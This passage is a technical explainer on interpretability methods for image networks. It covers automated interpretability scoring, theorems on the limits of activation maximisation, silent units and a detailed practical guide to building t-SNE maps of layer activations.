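Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automated the test with the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

The score relies on DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look, which its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. For each of the two test photographs, the program takes the average similarity to the strong references and subtracts the average similarity to the weak ones. Call the result $\Delta_+$ for the photograph that really activates the unit and $\Delta_-$ for the other. The probability of a correct answer is then

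$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{\alpha}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid and α, set to 0.16, matches the scores to the human range. Suppose the active photograph has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other photograph has 0.3 and 0.4. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.2, $\Delta_-$ is −0.1, and p is about 0.87. The MIS is the average of p over 20 such trials. (The paper prints α as a multiplier. With similarities between −1 and 1, that would cap the score at about 0.66, and the paper reports scores of 0.99, so the division here is presumably what the program does.)

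Across the units in the human dataset, the machine interpretability score (MIS) had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. Each human score comes from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect predictor would reach about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then computed the MIS for untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each, and ran the human test with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between.

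Without human participants, the team could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classify ImageNet better tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. These main results use photographs as references, so they measure how predictable units are from dataset examples and don't rank methods of feature visualisation.

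The score uses DreamSim, which only measures how alike images look, yet it reproduces nearly all the predictable variation in people's accuracy. People may do the test in much the same way, by matching pictures that look alike without working out what the unit detects.

The scores during training fit this suspicion. Units in an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many respond to colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined while the network's accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score partly reflects the simplicity of what a unit detects.

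In a small exploratory comparison, latents from two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored no better overall than the original units of the same layers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton's finding that SAEs split polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. A unit that responds to both cats and cars can already score well on the test, so separating the two can raise the score only slightly.

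### Tuning the method until the pictures please

An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems sets out a more general complaint about feature visualisation. The program adjusts pixels until the unit responds strongly, but researchers also adjust the penalties, transformations and step counts, and keep the changes that make the pictures easier to understand. They are therefore optimising the pictures for human approval as well as for the unit's response.

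The essay compares this with psychology's distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. A researcher who tries many analyses and publishes the one that gives a significant result has not tested a hypothesis. Similarly, someone who tries many regularisers and publishes the one that gives intelligible pictures has not shown that the network's units are intelligible. The obvious example is high-frequency patterns, which researchers remove largely because people can't read them. Nobody has proved that networks ignore these patterns in real photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes years of refinement that made the pictures more intuitively appealing, and cites the advice to be more sceptical the more intuitive something feels.

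I think the objection is right about what the pictures alone can support, but they still have value. The essay defends them as exploration that shows the most intelligible side of what a unit does. The prediction test avoids the circularity because the network's responses determine the correct answer, however polished the images are. Borowski and colleagues ran the test on the network for which researchers had tuned the optimised images, which gave those images an advantage. The optimised images helped people predict a unit's responses, but less than plain photographs did.

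Tuning the visualisation method on GoogLeNet may have made the other networks look worse in the 2023 comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues worried about this and found that settings chosen for GoogLeNet did not carry over, and that the best values could differ even between two units of the same layer. They therefore ran each search for at least 2,500 steps and until progress stalled, then raised the weight of the diversity term as far as they could while the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. This rule is principled, but it may have made the optimised images less useful, because a strong diversity term can add features unrelated to the unit. The first authors also judged by eye that the old settings were poor. However, GoogLeNet also comes out on top with photographs, where there is no method to tune, so at least part of its advantage comes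 from the network itself.

The automated score makes it faster to tune a visualisation method, since a researcher can now test changes on thousands of units overnight. Tuning for this score is better than tuning for pleasing pictures, but it can still mislead, because DreamSim misjudges some images. Researchers who tune a method this way should choose the settings on one set of units, report results on another, and have people check a sample, including some photographs that activate the unit only moderately.

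## What a maximising image leaves undetermined

Consider two units that each take a single number between 0 and 1 as their input. The first unit's activation equals its input, so f(x) = x. The second unit's activation, g(x), stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. A perfect search would return the same two inputs and the same two activations for both units, but at x = 0.8 the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is 0. (The second unit's activation is also 0 at every other point up to 0.9. If it climbed by a hair over that stretch, the minimum would be unique and the example would work just as well.)

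The prediction tests measured how well people do with optimised images, while *Don't trust your eyes* examines the best anyone could do. In the final version (2024), Geirhos and colleagues prove several theorems about what a function's extremes reveal about the rest of it, and they report experiments on ordinary trained networks.

### What the theorems say

The theorems assume a perfect search. For a unit f, it returns the input with the lowest activation, the input with the highest, and the two activations themselves:

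$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max})$$

An input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, such as the pixels of an image, and activations also lie between 0 and 1. A decoder D is any rule that predicts the activation for every input from these four items. It could be a formula, a program or a person. Its error, written ‖·‖∞, is the largest gap between the predicted and true activations over all inputs.

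One decoder offers a modest guarantee for every function. It ignores the images and always predicts the activation halfway between the lowest and the highest, so it is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Theorem 1 says that no decoder can guarantee anything better, even if the user knows that f belongs to a particular class of functions, such as neural networks. For every decoder D and every f in the class, the class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

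$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses a pair of functions similar to the pair above. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1 at x = 1. The other rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. The decoder receives the same four items for both functions, so it must make the same prediction. At x = 0.5 the true activations are 0 and 1, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. A network with ReLUs can compute any function made of straight pieces, so the proof also applies to neural networks.

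Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, close to the one people faced in the two-image test. The user only has to say whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, which means saying on which side of the midpoint m it falls. For every decoder and every f in the class that is not constant, there is again an f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) for which

$$\left\| \mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m} \right\|_\infty = 1$$

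Here $\mathbf{1}_{f' > m}$ equals 1 for inputs whose activation is above m and 0 otherwise, so the formula means that the decoder misclassifies at least one input.

By both theorems, every function has a lookalike that can make the decoder fail. The theorems do not imply that the decoder is wrong about every function, and no theorem could, because a decoder that always predicts f is right whenever the function is f.

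### Which assumptions would be enough

Geirhos and colleagues asked how much a user must already know about a unit for its two extremes to determine the rest of its behaviour. The table lists their answers. Exact prediction of the activation and prediction within a small error share a column because the answer is the same for both.

| What the user knows about the unit | Meaning | Can the user predict the activation? | Can the user tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
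|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | any function is possible | no | no |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | | no | no |
| It is Lipschitz, with a known constant L | the activation changes by at most L per unit of distance | no | only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine | it consists of straight pieces | no | no |
| It is monotonic | raising an input never lowers the activation | no | no |
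| It is convex | it never rises above the straight line between two of its points | no | no |
| It is affine, with several inputs | a weighted sum plus a constant | no | no |
| It is affine, with one input | a straight line | yes | yes |
| It is constant | the same activation for every input | yes | yes |

The opening pair satisfies several of these assumptions at once. Both functions are piecewise affine, monotonic and convex, so a user who knew all three properties still could not tell them apart. For convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove only that the error can reach a quarter of the range, but the error for this pair is larger. The two functions differ by 0.9 at x = 0.9, so any decoder is off by at least 0.45 for one of them. Moving the bend closer to 1 brings the error close to half the range.

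Knowing that a network is trained is a weak assumption in this theorem, because the training data can be anything. The proof uses data chosen so that the best-fitting function is the awkward one required, so it doesn't show that training on photographs produces such functions.

A Lipschitz constant L helps because it limits how suddenly a function can change. The functions in the proof climb the whole range over half the distance between the extremes. In one dimension, with the input and the activation both running from 0 to 1, that requires a slope of 2. If L is 1, the function must be f(x) = x. If L is 1.5, the activation at 0.8 must be at least 0.7, which is nearer the maximum than the minimum, but at 0.5 it can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. In image networks, invisible changes to the pixels can change a unit's activation a lot, so L is usually large. Networks that resist adversarial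 examples tend to have smaller constants, which fits the better optimised images that Zimmermann and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 trained to resist them.

Even for an affine unit, the simplest kind a network could have, the maximising input shows the sign of each weight but not its size. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the maximising input has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. Without its ReLU, for example, unit A in the small table of photographs outputs 1.5 times the first input plus 2 times the second, minus 1. Its output is lowest at (0, 0), where it is −1, and highest at (1, 1), where it is 2.5. Weights of 3.4 and 0.1 would give the same extremes, but for the input (1, 0) the output would be 2.4 instead of 0.5.

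The proof of the affine theorem includes this case, with the minimum at (0, 0), among those where the user can recover the function exactly. This appears to be a mistake, and correcting it broadens the negative result.

### Different paths through an ordinary network

The theorems show what could go wrong, without saying how often it does. For evidence about real networks, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether GoogLeNet processes an optimised image for a class in the same way as photographs of that class. They used units in the last layer because nobody disputes what those units are for. If the optimised image for "airplane" captures what the network uses to recognise airplanes, it should activate many of the same units along the way as a photograph of an airplane does. The check works like this:

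1. Pick ten classes at random and make ten optimised images for each with the 2017 method.
2. For each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, record the activations for an optimised image and for a photograph of the same class that the network classifies correctly.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation of the two lists, which compares how they rank the activations and is 1 when the rankings are identical.
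4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from the same class and for pairs from different classes.

Comparing every possible pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they took a sample. They then rescaled the results. If s is the average correlation for photographs of the same class, d the average for photographs of different classes and v the average for optimised images and photographs of the same class, the rescaled similarity is

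$$\frac{v - d}{s - d}$$

With invented correlations of 0.30 for s, 0.20 for d and 0.21 for v, the similarity would be 0.1. A value of 1 means that the network processes the optimised image as it would another photograph of the class, and 0 means that it processes the image as it would a photograph from a different class.

The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation also gave this pattern.

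A reviewer suggested that this might happen with any unusual input. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 is newer than ImageNet and has the same classes, but networks are typically 10 to 15 points less accurate on it. NINCO contains objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class activated the network far more similarly than optimised images and photographs did, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore doesn't explain the result.

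The controls are still all photographs, however, and an optimised image differs from a photograph in ways unrelated to its class, such as its unnatural colours and a pattern that may fill the frame. A drawing or silhouette of an airplane would be a fairer control. A network might recognise a silhouette through its later layers even though the early layers, which respond to texture and colour, process it very differently from a photograph. If silhouettes also scored near 0, a low score would be weaker evidence about whether an optimised image explains its unit.

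The rescaling also makes the early layers hard to interpret. The comparison goes position by position, so two photographs of airplanes match poorly if the airplanes are in different places. Early layers also respond to edges and colours that all classes share. The gap between s and d is therefore likely to be small in these layers. Geirhos and colleagues left out a few layers where the gap was below 0.01, because dividing by such a small number would have magnified noise. The evidence is stronger for the middle layers, where classes begin to separate, but it comes from the class units of one network, and Geirhos and colleagues say that results might differ for others.

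An optimised image could pass the check and still mislead about what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would activate the network much as the photographs do and would pass, although the unit ignores cows. VITAL would probably score well because it copies the activations of photographs in several layers, so a high score would mainly show that the copying had worked.

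### Units that never respond

Some units in ordinary networks, which Geirhos and colleagues call silent units, never activate for any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Many are silent because of batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel and adds a constant to it. If training leaves the channel with a very small scale or a large negative constant, the sum that reaches the ReLU is never positive, so the output is always 0.

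A search can still raise the sum before the ReLU, so activation maximisation produces an image even for a silent unit, and that image looks ordinary. An early version of the paper prints ten optimised images in a row, five from silent units and five from active ones, and only a footnote identifies which are which. A reader looking at many such images would conclude that the network has detectors that in fact play no part in how it handles its training photographs. Counting how often a unit is active on real images is an easy way to reveal the problem, and anyone who publishes an optimised image could print that count beside it.

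Silent units are an extreme case of a more general limit of activation maximisation. It shows only something about a unit's receptive field, the inputs that make it respond. Neuroscientists distinguish this from the projective field, the later cells a neuron affects and how it affects them. Lehky and Sejnowski argued in 1988, in a paper on a network that works out shape from shading, that a unit's function arises from both.

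Suppose two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and both respond to grey fur. The next layer gives one a weight of +2 for "wolf" and the other a weight of −2. Their optimised images would be the same, although the units have opposite effects on the wolf score. In a related criticism, Leavitt and Morcos warned in 2020 that a picture encourages people to assume that it represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour represents the network's. To learn a unit's projective field, researchers need to follow its outgoing weights or intervene on its activation.

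Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. The visualisations are therefore weak evidence in an audit of a developer who has something to hide.

### Are straighter units easier to predict?

The table of assumptions suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand from their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet for which Zimmermann and colleagues had already measured how well people predict each unit's response. For each unit, they ran 512 steps of activation maximisation from each of the 20 photographs that activate it most. At every step they measured the angle between successive gradients. In an affine unit the gradient never changes direction, so the angle would always be 0. Larger angles mean a more curved function.

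Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to have higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 over the first steps (p = 0.001). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was −0.13 and no longer significant. A second measure, the distance of the search from a straight line between its first and last images, was unrelated to the scores (0.02).

The early steps may matter more because they stay close to real photographs, where people also make their predictions. But a correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the units' ranks. Geirhos and colleagues also examined the correlation for many path lengths, so a p-value for the stretch with the strongest correlation overstates the evidence. They call the finding "very preliminary", which seems right.

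### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out guarantees but leave open whether optimised images are useful. The prediction tests suggest they are, up to a point, because the images helped people do better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, since a human decoder may happen to suit the functions one network computes. They add that nobody currently knows how to tell in advance whether a person will read a particular unit correctly.

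Their argument is also about the worst case. They note that the awkward functions in their proofs are very simple, so a trained network could easily contain them. They don't know how often training on real images produces such functions, and finding out would require a much better theory of what training does. The human scores are indirect evidence, because accuracy would have been near 50 percent if units that mislead people were as common as units that help them.

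However, that evidence applies only to extreme photographs, because people's accuracy with optimised images fell close to chance on less extreme ones. The opening functions f and g are similar in that they agree at both ends and differ in between. The comparison doesn't prove that real units have this shape, but it suggests treating an optimised image as a guide to strong responses only.

Some of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a decoder as failing if it is badly wrong about a single input, even though most possible inputs are images of random static that nobody cares about. They say the result would extend to other ways of measuring error, and acknowledge that not everyone will share their definition of understanding. Anyone who has the network can compute the activation for any photograph by running it, so a picture is useful for suggesting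 what to try next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already written in 2017 that feature visualisation would never be enough by itself. At the 2024 conference where the paper appeared, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues presented a poster that recommends the method for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but advises against using it to confirm them. The poster concludes from the path comparison that visualisations "do not explain how neural networks process natural images", whereas the paper says only that the comparison casts doubt on whether they do.

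Dataset examples also leave a unit's function undetermined. They fix its activation only for the photographs in the collection, and many functions agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. The usual practice of showing only the strongest examples makes this worse. Suppose the three strongest examples for both f and g are the inputs 0.95, 0.97 and 1. The two units look identical unless the reader also sees the activations, which are 0.95, 0.97 and 1 for f but 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for g. These show that g falls away faster. A single example at 0.8 would be enough to tell the units apart.

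Real inputs in general have this advantage, because a dataset search can sample the whole range of a unit's activations, while activation maximisation seeks the highest. A researcher who wants to know how a unit behaves on ordinary images should look at photographs from every part of its range, with the activation printed beside each.

Zhou and colleagues' method also avoids relying on a single maximum, by sampling from a distribution of images. If each extra unit of activation makes an input ten times as likely, and all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally common to begin with, about 24 percent of the samples for f would fall below 0.5, compared with 39 percent for g. With enough samples, the method would therefore distinguish two units that activation maximisation cannot, provided that the image generator it uses represents natural images accurately.

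## Making a t-SNE map of a layer

Activation maximisation and dataset examples describe one unit at a time, mostly when it is strongly activated. A t-SNE map is made from a table of activations like the one for the cat, the fox, the car and the teapot, so it covers every unit in the layer and includes both weak and strong activations.

### Building the table

A map shows only the inputs that went into it, so choosing them well matters more than most of the later settings. For an image classifier, a reasonable start is a few thousand photographs that the network did not train on, with similar numbers from each class of interest. Training photographs may make the classes look better separated than they are for new ones. It is also useful to collect several labels for each input, such as the class, the source of a photograph or the language of a text, for colouring the points on the finished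 map.

Which layer to map depends on the question. Training pushes the last hidden layer of a classifier to separate the classes, so a map of that layer with one cluster per class adds little to what the network's accuracy shows. Maps of several layers, made from the same inputs with the same settings, can suggest where in the network the classes become separated.

The program then runs the network on every input and records the layer's activations. A convolutional layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives 100,352 numbers per image. Averaging each channel over all positions, known as pooling, leaves 512. Pooling saves memory and also removes differences caused only by an object's position. Suppose a channel detects birds and the layer has only two positions. A photograph with a bird on the left gives (5, 0), one with a bird on the right gives (0, 5), and one without a bird gives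 (0, 0). The squared distance is 50 between the two bird photographs, but only 25 between either of them and the photograph without a bird. After averaging, the values are 2.5, 2.5 and 0, so the two bird photographs coincide, but the map can no longer show where anything is in an image. Taking the maximum instead of the average prevents a large background from diluting the activation of a small object.

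A language model has a vector for every token, so making a map involves choosing which token's vector to use. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole passage. But it also reflects which token it is, so if half the passages end in a full stop and half in a question mark, the map may separate them by punctuation. Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem but loses detail in long passages. The vector at the word "bank" is the natural choice for testing whether a layer separates the word's two meanings. In many transformers, the first token's vector is much longer than any other, so it is best left out of an average.

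### Scale, distance and a first reduction

t-SNE works only from distances, so a unit with activations up to 200 will swamp units with activations up to 2. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation gives every unit the same influence. It also magnifies units that are nearly silent, and units that are silent on every input have to go, because their standard deviation is 0. Rescaling has a less obvious cost too. A rotation of the activation space no longer leaves t-SNE's input unchanged, because rescaling treats the units' own axes as special. That is easier to defend for a layer with ReLUs than for the residual stream of a transformer.

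Most t-SNE programs measure Euclidean distance by default. Suppose a fifth photograph shows the same cat in better light and gives the vector (8, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the original cat, at (4, 0, 0), is 16, whereas the fox's is only 5. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. It is 0 for the two cats and 0.17 for the original cat and the fox. Which measure is better depends on whether the strength of a response should count. If the researcher first scales every row to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so any t-SNE program can use either. In an example in *Preserving global structure*, a documentation page for the Python library openTSNE, cosine distance improved a map that already had a good starting arrangement, judging only by how the pictures look.

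Researchers usually shorten the rows with PCA before running t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components, which sped up the calculation and suppressed some noise without severely distorting the distances. Fifty is also common. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it can lose a rare feature, which has little. A unit that responds at strength 5 to 10 of 10,000 inputs has a variance of about 0.025, so PCA will probably drop it in favour of units that vary a little on every input. Keeping more components reduces this risk, and skipping PCA avoids it.

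### Turning distances into probabilities

t-SNE replaces each distance with the probability that one input would pick another as its neighbour. For input i with activation vector $x_i$, the probability of picking input j is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

This is a bell curve centred on $x_i$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ sets the curve's width. Suppose a point has three neighbours, at squared distances 1, 1 and 16, and $2\sigma_i^2$ is 2. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.607 and 0.0003, which add up to 1.213, so the probabilities are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0003, and the point effectively has two neighbours.

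Perplexity makes this count exact. It is 2 raised to the power of the entropy of the probabilities:

$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If a point spreads its probability evenly over k neighbours, its perplexity is k. In the example, the perplexity is 2.005. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the program finds a separate bandwidth for each point that produces it. Perplexity always rises with the bandwidth, so the program can use a binary search. It tries a value, widens the curve if the perplexity is too low, narrows it if it is too high, and halves the range each time. For a perplexity of 2.5, the search would settle at a $2\sigma_i^2$ of about 8.6.

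| $2\sigma_i^2$ | Probability of each near neighbour | Probability of the far neighbour | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 2.46 |
| 8.6 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 2.79 |

Because each point has its own bandwidth, a point in a dense region gets a narrow curve and a point in a sparse region gets a wide one. This also means that $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ can differ, so t-SNE averages them and divides by the number of points n:

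$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The averaging helps to place outliers on the map. In the example, our point gives the far neighbour a probability close to 0, but our point may be one of the two points nearest to the far neighbour. The probability in that direction would then be about 0.5. With four points in total, $p_{ij}$ would be about 0.06, enough to affect where the far neighbour goes. If the program used one bandwidth for all pairs, the outlier's probabilities would all be close to 0 and it could land almost anywhere.

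### Why the page is too small

The program also computes probabilities for pairs of points in the map, so that it can compare them with the $p_{ij}$. t-SNE's predecessor SNE, which Hinton and Roweis introduced in 2002, computed these with another bell curve. SNE tended to pack all the points into the middle of the map.

Van der Maaten and Hinton traced this to the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance apart, but in a plane only three can. Volume also grows faster with distance in ten dimensions than in two. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, about one in a thousand lies within half the radius of the centre, compared with a quarter on a flat disc. A map that draws close neighbours at the right distance therefore has too little room for the moderately distant points and has to place them much too far away. In SNE, each misplaced point pulls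 only weakly on the others, but together the many small pulls crush the map into its centre and close the gaps between clusters.

In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) give an example with ten clusters in ten dimensions, all equally far apart. When they drew each cluster separately and then arranged the drawings to match the true distances as closely as possible, the clusters formed a ring with a radius of about 4.4. Each cluster was about 7.3 across, so fewer than four could fit on the ring without overlapping. t-SNE kept the clusters apart but drew some in a ring around others, although no cluster in the data was more central than any other.

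t-SNE gains the extra room by replacing the bell curve on the map with Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom. For map positions $y_i$ and $y_j$, the similarity is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve has a much heavier tail, meaning it falls more slowly with distance. The table compares how far apart two points must be on the map for the numerator to fall to a given value.

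| Value of the numerator | Distance with a bell curve, $e^{-d^2}$ | Distance with the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 9.95 |

Compared with the Gaussian curve used in SNE, t-SNE's Student-t curve hardly moves close neighbours, but it can place a pair with a hundredth of the maximum similarity almost five times as far apart. This makes room for moderately distant points and can open gaps between clusters. Because these gaps partly reflect the curve, their width is a poor measure of how separate the clusters are in the layer.

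### Moving the points

The program now has to place the points so that the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The measure penalises drawing close neighbours far apart more than drawing distant inputs close together. A pair of close neighbours drawn far apart, with a p of 0.1 and a q of 0.01, adds 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 to the cost. If the two values are swapped, so that distant inputs appear close together, the term is −0.02, and the only penalty is that the pair uses up similarity that other pairs need. This is why t-SNE preserves near neighbours much better than large distances.

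The gradient of the cost shows how each point moves:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij}) \frac{y_i - y_j}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}$$

To lower the cost, the program moves each point a small step against this gradient. (The update rule in the 2008 paper has a plus sign in front of the gradient, which would raise the cost.) If $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, the two points are too far apart and move closer. If it is smaller, they move apart. Splitting the bracket gives two forces. The $p_{ij}$ part pulls neighbours together, and the $q_{ij}$ part pushes every pair apart.

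The cost function has many local minima, and a cluster that has formed in two halves on opposite sides of the map may have trouble rejoining because all the other points repel each half. van der Maaten and Hinton address this with early exaggeration, which multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant during the first steps. A pair with a p of 0.001 and a q of 0.002 would normally move apart. With the factor of 12 that most modern programs use, p counts as 0.012, so the pair attracts strongly. Neighbours gather into tight clumps with wide gaps between them, which lets whole clusters move past one another. The original program used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of its 1,000 steps, whereas modern ones keep the factor of 12 for 250 steps.

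Much of the clustering happens in this phase. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, cite a proof that, for large numbers of points, it becomes equivalent to spectral clustering, an older method that groups points by how well connected they are in a graph of neighbours. Coda and colleagues add that when the data have only weak clusters, the program must stop this phase early to avoid creating false ones.

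### Choosing the settings

The values below are reasonable starting points for mapping a hidden layer. Much of the evidence for them comes from single-cell biology, where each point is a cell and each column is a gene. t-SNE uses only the distances between points, so the advice about optimisation should also apply to activations, but the best perplexity depends on the data.

| Setting | Starting value | When to change it |
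|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | with more than about 3,000 inputs, add a second value of about 1 percent of their number |
| Learning rate | number of inputs divided by 12, but at least 200 | rarely |
| Early exaggeration | 12 for 250 steps | if the data are only weakly clustered |
| Later exaggeration | none | about 4 with several hundred thousand inputs |
| Starting positions | the first two principal components, scaled to a standard deviation of 0.0001 | if the data are strongly curved |

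Van der Maaten and Hinton's often-quoted remark that performance is "fairly robust to changes in the perplexity", with typical values from 5 to 50, was about SNE. Their own t-SNE maps used 40. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) says nearly the opposite, that t-SNE can be very sensitive to perplexity and creates spurious clusters. The disagreement is partly about range. With 20,000 inputs, moving from 20 to 50 usually changes the map little, whereas moving from 5 to 500 produces a different picture.

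Perplexity also has to suit the size of the groups. If a class has only 20 inputs, each has 19 possible neighbours of its own class, and spreading its probability over these alone gives a perplexity of at most 19. At a perplexity of 30, each input in the class must therefore give some weight to inputs from other classes, and the class may not form a separate cluster on the map.

Larger perplexities bring out larger structures. *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) argues that t-SNE only needs a large enough perplexity to show global structure, and in its example the complete structure appeared only when perplexity exceeded 30 percent of the number of points. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* argues that no obvious setting moves t-SNE smoothly from local to global structure. Very large perplexities also slow the computation, because modern programs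 compute attraction only between each point and its nearest neighbours, and usually use three times as many neighbours as the perplexity. A practical compromise is to compute the probabilities twice, once with a perplexity of 30 and once with about 1 percent of the number of inputs (100 for 10,000 inputs), and average them.

The learning rate is the size of each step. The original program started at 100 and adapted the rate as it ran, and many later programs used a fixed 200. For large collections 200 is too small, and the map can stop with one cluster still split into several pieces. Setting the rate to the number of inputs divided by 12, the exaggeration factor, avoids this and gives 2,000 for 24,000 inputs. Some programs, including scikit-learn's, keep the factor of 4 in the gradient and need a quarter of that value.

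The original algorithm compares every pair of points, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 inputs, and Van der Maaten and Hinton considered it impractical much beyond that. Modern approximations handle millions of inputs, but mapping a layer rarely requires so many. In very large maps, clusters swell until they touch, and a constant exaggeration factor of about 4 helps prevent this. If there are too many inputs to use a large perplexity, one can first map a random sample of perhaps 25,000, place each remaining input near its closest neighbours in the sample, and use the result as the starting layout for a map of everything. Small groups need care in any of these procedures. A distinct group of 30 inputs among 30,000 contributes little to the first two principal components, and a large perplexity ties its points to unrelated ones, so the group may end up in the middle of the map.

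### Where the points start

For years, t-SNE programs started with the points in random positions. In 2019, Becht and colleagues compared t-SNE with UMAP, a newer method, on three collections of 320,000 to 820,000 cells and concluded that UMAP preserves global structure better. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, pointed out that this comparison had started t-SNE from random positions but UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that often gets the large-scale arrangement right by itself. They repeated the comparison with both kinds of start for each method. The table gives the correlation between distances in the original data and distances on the map.

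| Method and start | Samusik data | Wong data | Han data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The two methods perform about equally when given the same kind of start, and both do better with an informed start than a random one. Layouts from informed starts were also much more consistent between subsamples of the data. However, the best correlation for the Han data is only 0.30, so the large distances on a map are not trustworthy even with an informed start.

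Kobak and Linderman used a toy example, 7,000 points drawn from a slightly noisy circle, to show why the starting positions matter so much. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. From an informed start, both produced a circle. The attractive forces act only between close neighbours, so they can smooth each stretch of the circle but cannot untie the knot.

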